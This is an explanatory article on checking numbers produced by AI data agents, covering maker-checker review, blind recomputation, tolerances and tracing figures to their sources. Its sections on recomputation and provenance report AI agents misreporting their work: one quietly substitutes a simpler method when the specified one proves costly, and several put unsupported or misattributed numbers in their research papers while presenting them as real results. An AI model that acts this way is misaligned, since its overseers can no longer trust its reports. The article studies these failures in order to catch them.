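# Checking AI-produced numbers with a second, adversarial reviewer

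## What maker-checker review is and why AI-produced numbers need it

In maker-checker review, a term from banking, one party produces something and a second party examines it before anyone acts on it. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system analyses data, the maker is the agent or person who produces a number, and the checker is a second agent or person who tests it before it is used in a report or decision. An agent is an AI model that takes steps on its own, such as searching a company's files or running database queries, and uses the results to decide what to do next.

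The checker tests claims. A claim is a number together with the quantity, population, period and unit it is supposed to describe. Without these, a number such as 4,200 cannot be right or wrong. The claim "The company had 4,200 paying customers in Germany at the end of June" could be wrong because the figure includes free accounts, covers Austria as well, or dates from May.

### The banking rule and what AI engineers made of it

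The maker-checker rule requires at least two people for every transaction in a bank's information systems, one to enter it and another to approve it. If a clerk enters a $50,000 payment to a supplier, for example, the bank doesn't send the money until a colleague confirms the entry. Bankers also call this the four-eyes principle, and nearly all modern banks use it.

The maker-checker rule is one application of separation of duties, a principle of internal control that accountants have long relied on. A task is divided among several people so that nobody can complete or abuse it alone. The traditional example is a cheque that needs two signatures. Critical duties fall into four functions (authorising a transaction, holding the asset, keeping the records, and reconciling the records), and ideally nobody performs more than one. An employee who both receives cheques and writes off unpaid debts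 could pocket a payment and then erase the debt. If the two jobs belong to different people, they would have to collude to commit the same theft. Separation of duties also catches honest mistakes, such as a mistyped amount, but it is designed mainly to guard against people with a motive to cheat.

AI engineers have borrowed the term for pairs of agents. Microsoft's *Use group chat orchestration*, a training page for software developers, describes a "maker-checker loop" in which one agent proposes content or a solution and a second reviews and criticises it, repeating until the result is satisfactory. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, bases the same design on the principle that whoever produces work should not approve it. Macedo also classified by hand the 50 entries of the Loop Library, a public catalogue of reusable specifications that tell an agent what to pursue,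 how to check its work and when to stop. Of these, 78% used a single agent, 18% separated a maker from a checker, and 4% had a manager agent directing helpers. This is one researcher's classification of one catalogue, and the paper concerns coding agents rather than data analysis, but it suggests that separating maker from checker was still a minority practice in mid-2026.

Maker-checker review changed meaning when it moved from banking to AI. A bank's checker mainly confirms that the maker had the authority to enter a transaction and entered it as instructed, whereas an AI checker tests whether a statement is true. Authority matters little in the AI version because an agent can be authorised to query the sales table and still report the wrong total. Of the four accounting functions, AI checking is closer to reconciliation, the comparison of one record with another, than to authorisation.

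AI agents can also agree on a wrong number simply because both misread the same column, whereas two bank employees who approve a false payment have usually conspired, which is rare and risky. Microsoft's stopping condition, a "satisfactory" result, is therefore weak evidence by itself that a number is correct. Agreement between maker and checker is evidence only to the extent that the checker has gone back to the raw data, meaning the records from which the number should follow, as they were before the maker filtered, joined or summarised them.

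### How a data agent arrives at a number

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about the data on OpenAI's internal platform, which has more than 3,500 users and 70,000 datasets. An employee types a question in ordinary language. The agent interprets it, looks for suitable tables, writes and runs a query in SQL (the standard language for databases), and summarises the result in a sentence or a report. Any of these steps can fail without an error message, because a database raises an error only when it cannot execute a query, and a query that answers the wrong question can still run.

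Errors can start with an ambiguous question. If someone asks about business growth without giving dates, OpenAI's agent asks for clarification, and if it gets no reply, it may assume the last seven or 30 days. That default is sensible, but an employee who meant the whole quarter would get a correct number for a different period.

An AI can also choose the wrong table. One OpenAI employee complained of many similar tables, some of which include logged-out users and some of which don't, and either kind gives a believable user count.

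Then comes the query itself. Xu and colleagues list three common faults that can "silently invalidate results" even when the tables are the right ones:

- Many-to-many joins. A join combines two tables by matching rows on a shared field. Suppose a customer placed two orders, for $100 and $50, and also opened two support tickets. A query that joins orders to tickets by customer pairs each order with each ticket. That makes four rows, and the customer's revenue adds up to $300 instead of $150.
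- Filter pushdown errors. Pushing a filter down means applying a condition, such as "completed orders only", at an earlier stage of the query to save time. Where the earlier filter is not equivalent to the later one, the query keeps or drops the wrong rows.
- Unhandled nulls. A null is an empty cell. If two shops out of ten sent no sales figures, SQL's averaging function skips them and returns the mean of the other eight, with nothing in the output to show it.

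A correct query can still return a wrong result when the records are incomplete. OpenAI's agent once had to explain an apparent dip in the use of connectors, a ChatGPT feature, in December 2025. The cause was a logging fault that began on 13 November. An older stream of usage records went empty, and the system undercounted usage until a newer record took over. Anyone who only counted the rows would have reported a fall in usage.

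Last, the agent puts the result into words. Here it can report a count of accounts as a count of people, omit a percentage's denominator, or misattribute a number by attaching a real value from its files to the wrong thing.

OpenAI's agent checks its own intermediate results. If a query returns zero rows because of a bad join, the agent investigates and tries again. This helps when a result looks wrong, but the $300 customer above and an average over eight shops both look plausible.

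An AI tool used in the United States government made simple errors of this kind. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, had built the tool to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) might cancel. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, some $37 billion in all, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In a companion analysis of the tool's instructions, ProPublica traced the wrong values to outdated versions of contracts and to irrelevant numbers that the model had picked up from the page. The model saw only the first 10,000 characters of each document. Accurate values were available in USASpending, a public database, so a checker could have exposed the error with a few lookups, and the identical values were a clear reason to check. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and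 Lavingia gave the list to VA employees for others to decide what to cancel. He said that staff later corrected the values and that no contract ended without human review. Whether the inflated values influenced any cancellation is unknown. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) shows that human review in the department's wider contract-cutting drive was hurried, but also reports that the department's watchdog found the process generally in line with the requirements for ending contracts.

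### Why the errors happen and why tests rarely catch them

Anthropic's data team (2026) uses Claude, the company's own AI model, to answer 95% of the company's business analytics queries, and puts overall accuracy at about 95%. The team attributes the overwhelming majority of wrong answers to three causes.

One source of error is ambiguity about which data a concept refers to. "Active users" sounds like a single quantity, but somebody has to decide which actions count as activity, whether to include fraudulent accounts and how far back to look. Different tables reflect different decisions. The team says the most common error by far is failing to match a concept to the one correct table, column and definition.

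Another is staleness. Data sources, business definitions and table layouts change constantly, and an agent working from outdated documentation gives subtly wrong answers. On the team's test questions, accuracy fell from about 95% at launch to about 65% within a month, until the engineers began updating the agent's reference documents with every change to the data.

The remaining cause is retrieval failure, in which the right information exists and is properly labelled, but the agent does not find it among what may be millions of fields. Better search is only part of the remedy. When the team gave the agent thousands of earlier queries to search, and confirmed that it read them before every answer, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Those queries had contained the answers to about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong. The team concluded that the agent had access to earlier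 work but lacked a way to connect a new question to the right entity.

All three causes concern meaning and sources. Anthropic considers the SQL trivial once the agent has mapped the question correctly, but Xu and colleagues warn that results go wrong even after an analyst has found the right tables. The two companies run different systems and neither reports error counts by type, so there isn't enough evidence to say which view is right. A checker has to examine both the definition behind a number and the arithmetic that produced it.

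Code is easier to check than analytics. Anthropic's team points out that a coding problem usually has many acceptable solutions, and that documentation and tests provide natural guardrails, since running the program shows whether it passes. An analytics question often has one correct answer from one correct source, and no deterministic way to prove that a given answer is correct. A deterministic check is a fixed rule or program that gives the same verdict every time on the same input. In Macedo's collection of loops, half relied mainly on such a check and another fifth on a rule applied to the text, while 22% relied on a model's judgement. A fixed rule can reject a market share of 130% or a table that hasn't been refreshed since March, but it can't establish that the answer uses "active" in the sense the person asking intended.

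The contrast with code is only partial, because both companies test their agents against known answers. OpenAI pairs each test question with a handwritten SQL query, runs it alongside the agent's query and compares the two. Anthropic ties its test answers to a fixed date so that they stay correct as the data change. But these tests only cover questions that somebody has already answered. A new question has no reference answer to check the agent's answer against.

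The person who asked often cannot catch the error either. Self-service analytics is for people who do not know the tables, so they cannot be expected to notice that the agent used the wrong one. Anthropic's team says it has no robust solution for "silent" failures, in which an answer is plausible but wrong and people use it without objection. The team labels each answer with its source and freshness, compares each domain's main figures daily with an approved dashboard, and requires explicit human sign-off on anything going to the company's leadership.

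### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A checker can also be wrong, either by passing a wrong number (a miss) or by rejecting a right one (a false alarm).

| | The number is wrong | The number is right |
|---|---|---|
| **The checker rejects it** | Error caught | False alarm |
| **The checker passes it** | Miss | Correct pass |

How much a verdict is worth depends also on the base rate, the share of the maker's numbers that are wrong before any check. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the share of wrong numbers that the checker misses and *f* for the share of right numbers that it rejects. The share of rejected numbers that really are wrong is then

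*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Suppose a checker misses one wrong number in five and rejects one right number in ten. If it reviews 1,000 numbers and 5% are wrong, it catches 40 of the 50 wrong numbers but also rejects 95 of the 950 right ones. So 40 of its 135 rejections, about 30%, are justified, and about 1% of the numbers it passes are wrong. If 35% of the numbers are wrong, the same checker catches 280 of the 350 wrong numbers and rejects 65 of the 650 right ones. Then 81% of its rejections are justified, but 70 of the 655 numbers it passes, nearly 11%, are wrong.

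Those two base rates correspond to the 95% and 65% accuracy that Anthropic measured before and after its documentation went stale. They are only a rough guide because Anthropic's standard workflow already includes a review step, so the share of wrong numbers before any check may well be higher. Still, neglecting the documentation for a month would be enough to change how likely a rejection or a pass is to be correct.

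### Adversarial checks, second looks and quick lookups

In an adversarial check, the reviewer assumes that a claim is false and passes it only on evidence. Anthropic instructs its own data agent to get such a check for every query. Before giving a final answer, the agent must call a separate reviewing agent, fix any serious fault the reviewer finds, submit the query again and "not self-certify". The reviewer challenges the assumptions behind the answer, and adding this kind of review raised accuracy on the team's test questions.

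Asking the same model to look again is a much weaker procedure. A model that has taken "active" to mean "logged in" will reread its query and find that it counts logins correctly. Macedo cites research in which models that reconsidered their own reasoning without outside feedback did not reliably improve and sometimes did worse. Macedo also cites work in which a model that graded its own output gave rising scores while quality stalled or fell. None of this research concerned figures from a database, so applying it to them is an inference, though a natural one, because a second look adds no information about whether the model used the right table. Checking that requires evidence from outside the first answer, such as the raw data, the definition of the metric or a fresh calculation.

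Many questions are quick lookups, low-stakes questions that the agent can answer in one pass without a second reviewer. Examples include roughly how many rows a table holds or which month had the most support tickets. Whether a question counts as a quick lookup depends more on the stakes than on the difficulty of the query. The stakes can change after the answer arrives, such as when someone pastes a casual figure into a slide for the board. Anthropic's source label is useful then because it can show that the figure came from a raw table of unknown freshness and needs verification before it goes to the board.

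## Recomputing the number from raw data

In recomputation, the checker derives the number again from the raw data without using the maker's working. This gives the most direct evidence about the number that is independent of the maker's answer. The recomputation is blind if the checker also does not know what number the maker got. A checker who sees the maker's query tends to read it line by line and ask whether each line looks reasonable. With only the question, the checker must decide independently which table to use, which rows to include and what to divide by. Most of the wrong answers that Anthropic's team traced came from decisions of that kind.

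### An order-value claim from start to finish

Suppose an online shop's data agent reports that average order value rose from $50 to $60. It got the $60 by dividing $60,000 of sales by the 1,000 rows in May's order table.

Before any checking, someone writes the claim out in full: "The average value of a completed order, meaning sales in US dollars before refunds divided by the number of orders, was $50 in April and $60 in May, across all customers." The short version left out whether refunds and cancelled orders count. If maker and checker fill such gaps differently, they will get different numbers even if neither makes a mistake. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce published findings. Its automated judge checks for matches in the population, the coding of variables, the outcome measure, the grouping,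 the denominator, the method of standardisation, the time periods and the settings of the statistical model. A conflict on an assumption the result depends on makes the method invalid.

The checker then receives the claim with its values removed, the definition of a completed order and access to the order table. It does not receive the maker's query or the $60, and it isn't told that anything rose. The answer can still leak through a chart or a summary file in the same folder. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tried to have a model review research reports without knowing their conclusions, but the accompanying files revealed them. The review still produced six substantive findings that six earlier reviews had missed, which is encouraging for blinding, although Dong calls the comparison uncontrolled. In *Wrong but Useful* (2026), a study of messages between AI agents,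 separate agents rewrote the major analyses without seeing the original code, but some of their plans contained earlier aggregate results. An agent may also find the answer elsewhere, so *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* gives no credit for a result that an agent recalled, copied or searched for instead of computing, though agents may consult documentation and variable definitions.

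Now the checker derives the number. It counts the rows in the May table and gets 1,000, then counts the distinct order numbers and gets 960. Forty rows of $300 each are second copies of orders already in the table, perhaps because a nightly data load ran twice. Without the copies, the average is

($60,000 − 40 × $300) / (1,000 − 40) = $48,000 / 960 = $50.

A claimed rise depends on two numbers, so the checker also recomputes April's average and again gets $50, which means the average did not rise. The duplicates lifted the average only because the copied orders were larger than usual. Forty extra copies of $50 orders would have inflated total sales without changing the average, so checking only the average would not have revealed them.

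The checker found the error because it counted distinct order numbers. If it had divided total sales by the number of rows, it would also have got $60, and the two wrong calculations would have agreed. Blind recomputation gives the checker a chance to notice duplicates, but it still has to run a query to find them. Dong gave a model scientific tables of 120 rows and planted faults in some of them. Twenty of the tables had 12 duplicate rows each, and the model read each of those tables four times without flagging any. A fixed rule that compares every row with every other catches all such cases.

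Last, the checker compares its $50 with the maker's $60 and explains the gap with evidence the maker can examine, rather than only reporting "does not match". For example, a list of 40 repeated order numbers lets anyone confirm the fault in a minute.

### What rerunning the maker's query can show

If the checker had only rerun the maker's query, it would have got $60 again. A matching rerun shows that the query runs, that the maker did not invent or mistype the result, and that the data have not changed in a way that affects it. Dong took 74 correct scientific programs and planted an error in the reported output of each, such as a flipped sign, two transposed digits or a value a thousand times too large. Rerunning the programs and comparing the results with the reports exposed 70 of the 74 errors. But the programs themselves were correct, and a rerun cannot expose a fault in a program because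 it only compares the report with that program's output.

Such faults are common in data analysis. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that checks its own plans as it works. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of 1,054 benchmark tasks. In 405 of those runs (70%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no failure. One task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged them without specifying how the entries matched, so the database paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. In another case, a join dropped a year of data. Rerunning the code would raise no error in either case.

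An agent can also replace the method it was supposed to use. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had AI agents attempt four machine-learning research projects from idea to finished paper. One project called for a particular model of an environment combined with a tree-search planner. The coding agent hit computing limits after 1% of the training steps and rewrote the training program around a simpler, more familiar method. Rerunning the new program could only have confirmed the simpler method's results. A checker working from the project's written specification would have had to build the planner, and would have found that the agent's program lacked one.

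Some researchers already record the two kinds of check separately. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of memory in models that control robots, reports that for one experiment the files matched byte for byte and the tests passed when rerun, but notes that these checks did not recompute the result. For other experiments, a second implementation that shared no code with the original produced the same statistics. This rules out an arithmetic mistake, but not an error common to both implementations.

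Recomputing from the raw data can also show that a suspicious number is correct. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an evaluation of small coding agents, reported the same p-value, 0.6034, for two separate comparisons. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference.) A reader could easily suspect a copying error. The researchers recalculated all 104 quantities behind their decisions from the individual runs, and every one matched the original reports. The two p-values came from different data, 63 against 62 solved runs out of 288 in one comparison and 103 against 101 out of 512 in the other. Because the researchers used their own published software, the recalculation tested whether the reports matched the data but did not test their choice of method.

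### Setting the tolerance

Two correct calculations often differ in the last digits because of rounding. The tolerance is the largest gap the checker will treat as agreement, and it should depend on the kind of number. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), a test of AI models on data-science tasks, accepts test statistics and other statistical results within 0.01 of the reference value. For database queries, it compares the returned rows directly, ignoring only their order. A business can similarly require counts of orders to match exactly while allowing averages to differ by a cent.

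A tolerance can be absolute, such as one cent, or relative, such as 0.1%. Many programs combine the two. If *a* is the maker's number and *b* the checker's, they agree when

|*a* − *b*| ≤ *t*<sub>abs</sub> + *t*<sub>rel</sub> × |*b*|.

The combination fails for numbers close to zero, where the relative tolerance becomes tiny and the result depends almost entirely on the absolute tolerance. The rerun in Dong's experiment missed four errors, all for this reason. The comparison used the default settings of NumPy, a widely used numerical library, which set the absolute tolerance to 0.00000001. If the correct value is a trillionth and the report gives a billionth, the report is wrong by a factor of a thousand and still passes.

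When numbers are large, the relative part of the tolerance can allow large errors. A tolerance of 1% on annual sales of $60 million would allow an error of $600,000. The tolerance can also be larger than the reported change. If a maker reports that average order value rose from $50.00 to $50.40, a tolerance of 1% allows a gap of 50 cents, so a checker who found no rise would have to pass the claim. The tolerance should be well below the smallest difference that would change the decision. For a claim about a change, the checker should apply the tolerance to the change as well as to the two values.

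People should also set the tolerance before they see the result, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that a gap is close enough. *Wrong but Useful* had to rebuild one of its statistical tests from a written description because the original program was no longer available. It decided in advance to accept a difference of up to three labels between the old and new ranges, and the largest difference was one label.

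### How VADE reproduces an analysis blind

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed protocol of this kind. The VADE system turns company filings, court documents and other professional sources into test questions for AI agents. Every question needs a reliable reference answer, but no program can prove an answer right. One agent therefore writes a reference analysis, and a second agent, the reproducer, tries to reach the same conclusions independently.

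The reproducer receives the objective of the analysis, the relevant source passages and a description of each required output, including its unit but not its value. The outputs have neutral labels such as "output-001". The reproducer does not see the reference analysis, its derivation or the final wording of the question. For every output, it must show its calculation and list the passages it used. If the evidence does not determine an output, it must report a gap instead of guessing.

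A third agent compares the two analyses output by output and records an exact match, a match within tolerance, a difference or a failure to reproduce. It may not widen a tolerance. Even when the analyses agree, it rechecks the evidence in case both used the same wrong company, period or version of a source. It then looks for the cause of each difference that matters. If the reference analysis has a defect, the work goes back for repair, and if the reproducer made a mistake, the reproduction starts again. If the cause remains unclear, the case goes to an independent adjudicator. After two repairs fail to resolve the same conflict, VADE drops the candidate.

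Chen and colleagues give the example of Public Storage, a storage rental company. Its published profit margin fell by 1.2 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026 and by 0.5 points over the first half of the year, so the quarterly fall was 0.7 points larger. The same calculation from the dollar amounts gives 0.76 points. Both figures are right. They differ because the company rounds its published margins to one decimal place, and a tolerance of 0.01 points would have produced a false alarm. The reproducer's first attempt recovered the margins but left out a required breakdown of the difference. Its second attempt reproduced all nine outputs.

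Reproducing the analyses exposed a defect in the reference analysis for 5.9% of the candidate tasks in finance and 16.2% of those in law. These rates include only the maker's faults that remained after programs had compared every quotation with its source and redone every arithmetic step, so a maker whose work had not gone through such checks would probably have a higher rate. The tasks involve interpreting documents as well as calculating, so neither percentage estimates how often a sales figure from a database is wrong.

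One weakness of the protocol is that the reproducer sees only the passages that earlier agents selected. In a banking example, a question passed reproduction even though a source outside the selection supported a different answer. A data checker needs the raw data because it would have the same problem with the maker's cleaned extract. If the maker accidentally removed every order paid by bank transfer while preparing the extract, the checker would reproduce the same wrong total.

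### When the numbers differ

When the recomputed number differs from the original, either one may be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which concerns coding agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in the programs that graded the agents' work. In all but one case, the researchers first blamed the model. Software tests differ from database queries, but anyone who assumes the second calculation is correct can make the same mistake with a sales figure.

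To find the cause, analysts usually break the number down until they can see which part differs. In the order example, the maker and checker would first compare their row counts, 1,000 and 960. Listing the 40 extra rows would show the repeated order numbers. If the counts had matched but the totals had not, they would next compare totals by week or by country. Often they find that they used different definitions, each of which a competent analyst could defend, and someone has to decide which one to use.

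The checker must also calculate the quantity itself rather than accept an intermediate figure from the maker. One grading program in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* used a measurement that the agent's software reported about itself, though it could have calculated the measurement from the software's output. When the researchers renamed one field in that output without changing any numerical logic, every check passed.

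### Recomputing compared with reading the maker's work

Reading an analysis for faults takes less work than redoing it, so recomputation is worthwhile only if it catches more of them. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They collected 133 defects that blind reproduction had exposed, 56 in finance and 77 in law, and gave the unrepaired analyses to an inspector. The inspector used the same model and budget as the reproducer, but it saw both the reference analysis and the evidence. A second inspector then read the first one's report and checked the analyses again.

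| | Defects | Found | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56 | 35 | 3 | 18 |
| Law | 77 | 41 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 133 | 76 (57%) | 15 (11%) | 42 (32%) |

Repairing 29 of the 42 missed defects meant changing the main conclusion. The inspectors found most numeric errors, errors of scope and cases of missing evidence. They did worst where the analysis was consistent but the same evidence supported another reasonable answer, missing 16 of those 28 defects. An inspector who follows a sound chain of steps has no reason to object, but a reproducer may take the other path and get a different answer.

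The experiment is biased towards reproduction because reproduction had already caught all 133 defects. It cannot show how many defects the inspectors would have found that the reproducer missed. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the two methods work best together. A model wrote 50 finance tasks with reference answers in a single pass, and 16 of the answers were defective. A review against the sources found 12 of them, and only reproduction exposed the other 4. The same two checks found 4 defective answers among 50 tasks that had gone through VADE's full process, so the reproduction and later reviews in that process had let some errors through.

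A reviewer who knows the reported answer can also recalculate it. Dong planted 25 errors so that the report, the results file and the log all showed the same wrong value. A model that read these files together with the code flagged 23 of the 25, usually by recalculating the result, though two of its objections rested on faulty calculations. The advantage over plain reading may come largely from redoing the calculation, whether or not the reviewer has seen the answer. But these calculations were small enough to do by hand, and a model cannot total a million rows by reading them.

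The case for blinding becomes stronger as makers improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges rejected wrong answers less often when a stronger model had written them. These models are now old and none of the tasks involved a database, but the effect plausibly carries over to database queries. A capable agent that chooses the wrong table will still write a neat query with a sensible explanation. A blind checker never reads the explanation, so it cannot be persuaded by it, although Zhou and colleagues did not test blind checkers.

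### Double programming in clinical trials

Medical statisticians recomputed numbers this way long before AI agents existed. In independent double programming, two people separately write programs for the same analysis from the same written plan, then compare the outputs. The duplicated work is easy to justify because an error in the main result of a drug trial can affect how doctors treat patients.

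*Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2017 survey of Britain's registered clinical trials units. Of the 31 units that replied, 24 used independent programming, 10 reviewed the code, and only 2 had another statistician rerun the existing program. Most of the 24 concentrated on the trial's primary outcome, the main result it sets out to measure. The British medicines regulator accepts double programming but does not require it. A unit may instead check the output in detail against the raw data and review the code, or reuse programs it has already validated.

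*Risk-proportionate clinical trial monitoring* describes a non-commercial unit where a statistician from outside the trial independently programs the safety data, the analysis of the primary outcome and the derivation of that outcome from the underlying variables. The unit considers this especially important when the outcome has a complex definition based on several variables. Business metrics such as "active customers" are similar, because most of the room for error is in turning raw events into the thing to count.

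The two programmers also have to agree on where to start. Participants in Gamble and colleagues' workshops asked whether validation begins with extracting the raw data, with deciding which patients belong in the analysis, or later. If both programmers start from the same prepared dataset, a patient wrongly left out of it is missing from both results, so the outputs match despite the error.

There is little evidence on how many errors double programming catches. Zheng, of the drug company Takeda, wrote in 2019 that no research existed on its reliability and offered a mathematical model instead. The model treats a program as a series of steps. If only one programmer makes a mistake at a step, the outputs differ and the comparison exposes the error. If both make the same mistake, the comparison misses it. If each programmer independently makes a mistake at 2% of steps, both go wrong at the same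 step only once in 2,500 steps, and even then their wrong results may differ. But the mistakes are not independent when both programmers misread the same ambiguous sentence in the plan. The wide use of double programming shows that statisticians trust it, but not what share of errors it would catch if AI agents did the work.

### Which errors recomputation exposes

Recomputation exposes an error when a checker working from the question is likely to do the step differently. Six kinds of error in data analysis fit that description:

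- Duplicates. The checker counts distinct orders instead of rows, as in the order-value example.
- Joins. In the case of the customer whose $150 of orders became $300 after a join with support tickets, a checker who adds up the orders table alone gets $150.
- Filters. If a column contains "USA" and the maker's query selects "United States", the query drops every American sale. A checker who first lists the values in the column will write the filter correctly.
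- Denominators. If 300 purchases came from 10,000 visits by 6,000 people, the conversion rate is 3% per visit and 5% per person. The written claim tells the checker which one to calculate.
- Units. Dong planted tables in which some values had been converted to another unit. In one of them, a model objected that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. The figure was in ångströms, a unit 100 times larger.
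- Arithmetic. If 100 orders average $40 in one region and 900 average $60 in another, the average order is worth $58. A maker who averages the two averages gets $50.

Automatic rules can catch some of these errors with less work. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, which checks an agent's operations as the agent works. For example, it rejects a merge that doesn't specify how to match rows, or a filter for a value that is missing from a complete list of the column's values. Data transformation errors, which include faulty joins, affected 12.4% of delivered answers with DS-STAR and 3.7% with RADAR. The rate of errors in choosing the data or its scope differed much less, at 17.6% with DS-STAR and 15.6% with RADAR.

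A blind checker has to choose the data again, so recomputing the number can expose scope errors that a rule misses. It catches these errors only if the checker chooses different data from the maker.

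## Tracing a reported number to its source

Besides recomputing a number, a checker can follow it back to the file, query or run that produced it. The record of that origin is the number's provenance. Tracing usually takes less work than redoing an analysis, since the checker only has to find the right record and read it. Tracing also targets errors where the maker calculates a value correctly but reports it as the result of something else.

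In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. The model answered 256. That number appears in an official holdings report, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. A checker who only searched the report for "256" would find it and accept an answer that is too small by a factor of more than 11,000.

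Zhu and colleagues therefore give every number three separate verdicts. The value verdict records whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The binding verdict records whether the number refers to what the claim describes, including the right company, quantity, period, unit and scope. The support verdict records whether the cited source is authoritative and backs both the number and its meaning. The figure of 256 shares passes on value but fails on binding and support. A figure that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, took from a JPMorgan pay table gets the same verdicts. The table showed $542, but the model reported $0.54 million because it read dollars as thousands of dollars.

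### Misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, looked for this kind of error in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. The papers came from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. For each problem, an agent had to run experiments, write a paper, and hand in its code and logs. The instructions required every number in the paper to trace to an entry in the logs.

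An AI judge then tested the 135 submissions for integrity. A submission had to meet every integrity criterion to pass, and only 21 did. Lee and colleagues count 85 submissions with numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence and 90 in which the paper did not match the code. The pass count depends partly on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12, while the official judge had passed 6.

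Alfaqeeh and colleagues went through the judge's individual verdicts to test whether the agent had invented its results, as commentators often say of such failures. Criteria that compared the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, and those that traced numbers to their records failed 38%. Criteria for more blatant cheating, such as typing a result into the code instead of computing it, failed about 1%. In a typical failure, the paper reported 400 rounds of training but the logs showed 320.

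*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 300 runs by other agents. Two AI auditors recorded 3,964 integrity violations, and 57.6% of them were manipulated reporting or inflated contributions. The paper interprets this as widespread misreporting of work that the agents had actually done. Many of those violations concern words rather than numbers, so the figure supports the general pattern but does not measure how often numbers are misattributed.

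To measure those, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. The annotators saw each number in its sentence or table, next to the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files. They found that 45 of the numbers were not results at all, but settings or extraction errors. The other 211 divided as follows:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
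|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The files contain the value only as the result of something else | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 existed in the agent's files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic check had already approved, and after correcting for that, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers come from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Their weighted results imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all the reported results lacked support.

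Three of the examples show how different these errors can be:

- One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method. In the files, 0.0453 was a standard deviation, a measure of spread, from a different run.
- Another paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method. The files record that value for the baseline, the simpler method used for comparison.
- A third paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations. The only match was a timing line showing that one step took 1.57 seconds.

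An agent could plausibly have copied the first two numbers from the wrong row. The third looks more like a coincidence, and coincidences are a serious problem for the estimate of four in five. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also changed 1,351 reported numbers slightly, so that each new value was certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered values still occurred somewhere in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, because the files hold so many numbers. We can tell from the labels that these 47 numbers lacked support from the right source, but not how many the agent miscopied and how many it made up. "Not found" doesn't prove invention either, since an agent may compute a value and never save it.

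The labels look fairly reliable. Two annotators, both members of the research team, independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45. They agreed on four of those 45 only after one annotator revised the label following a check against the written rules.

Zhu and colleagues' evidence from company filings is less open to the objection about coincidence, because each agent had to cite the passage it used. They asked three agents 540 questions. Depending on the agent, 68% to 82% of the claims that failed any of the three checks had a correct value attached to the wrong thing, including correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The share is 54% to 72% if we exclude calculations that merely reached a different result from the reference answer. The agents did worst on questions about the combined holding of a group of firms, like the one about Point72. On these questions, about 91% of their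 numbers matched the source, but fewer than half described the right holding. Only nine groups were suitable for these questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### How a program can trace a number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a deterministic program that traces numbers without using an AI model. It collects numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from a paper, and the words around them. Then it indexes every number in the agent's result files, along with the words in the number's label, line and file path. It ignores anything the agent wrote for human readers, because a number in the agent's notes isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

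The program first looks for matching values. If a paper gives the value *v* to *d* decimal places, an entry *u* in the files matches when it rounds to *v*:

|*u* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10<sup>−*d*</sup>.

For percentages, the program also tries 100 × *u*, so that 8.04% matches 0.0804. It sets aside matches in bulk data, such as tables of more than 200 rows, because a summary figure rarely comes from a raw listing.

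Next, the program scores how well the words around each remaining match fit the words around the claim. Let *C* be the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper and *E* the set of words attached to the entry. The score is the number of words in both sets, divided by a term that penalises long, generic labels:

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

Here |*C* ∩ *E*| counts the shared words and |*C* ∪ *E*| counts the distinct words in the two sets combined. The score runs from 0, when no words match, to 1, when the sets are identical. The program keeps the highest score among the matching entries.

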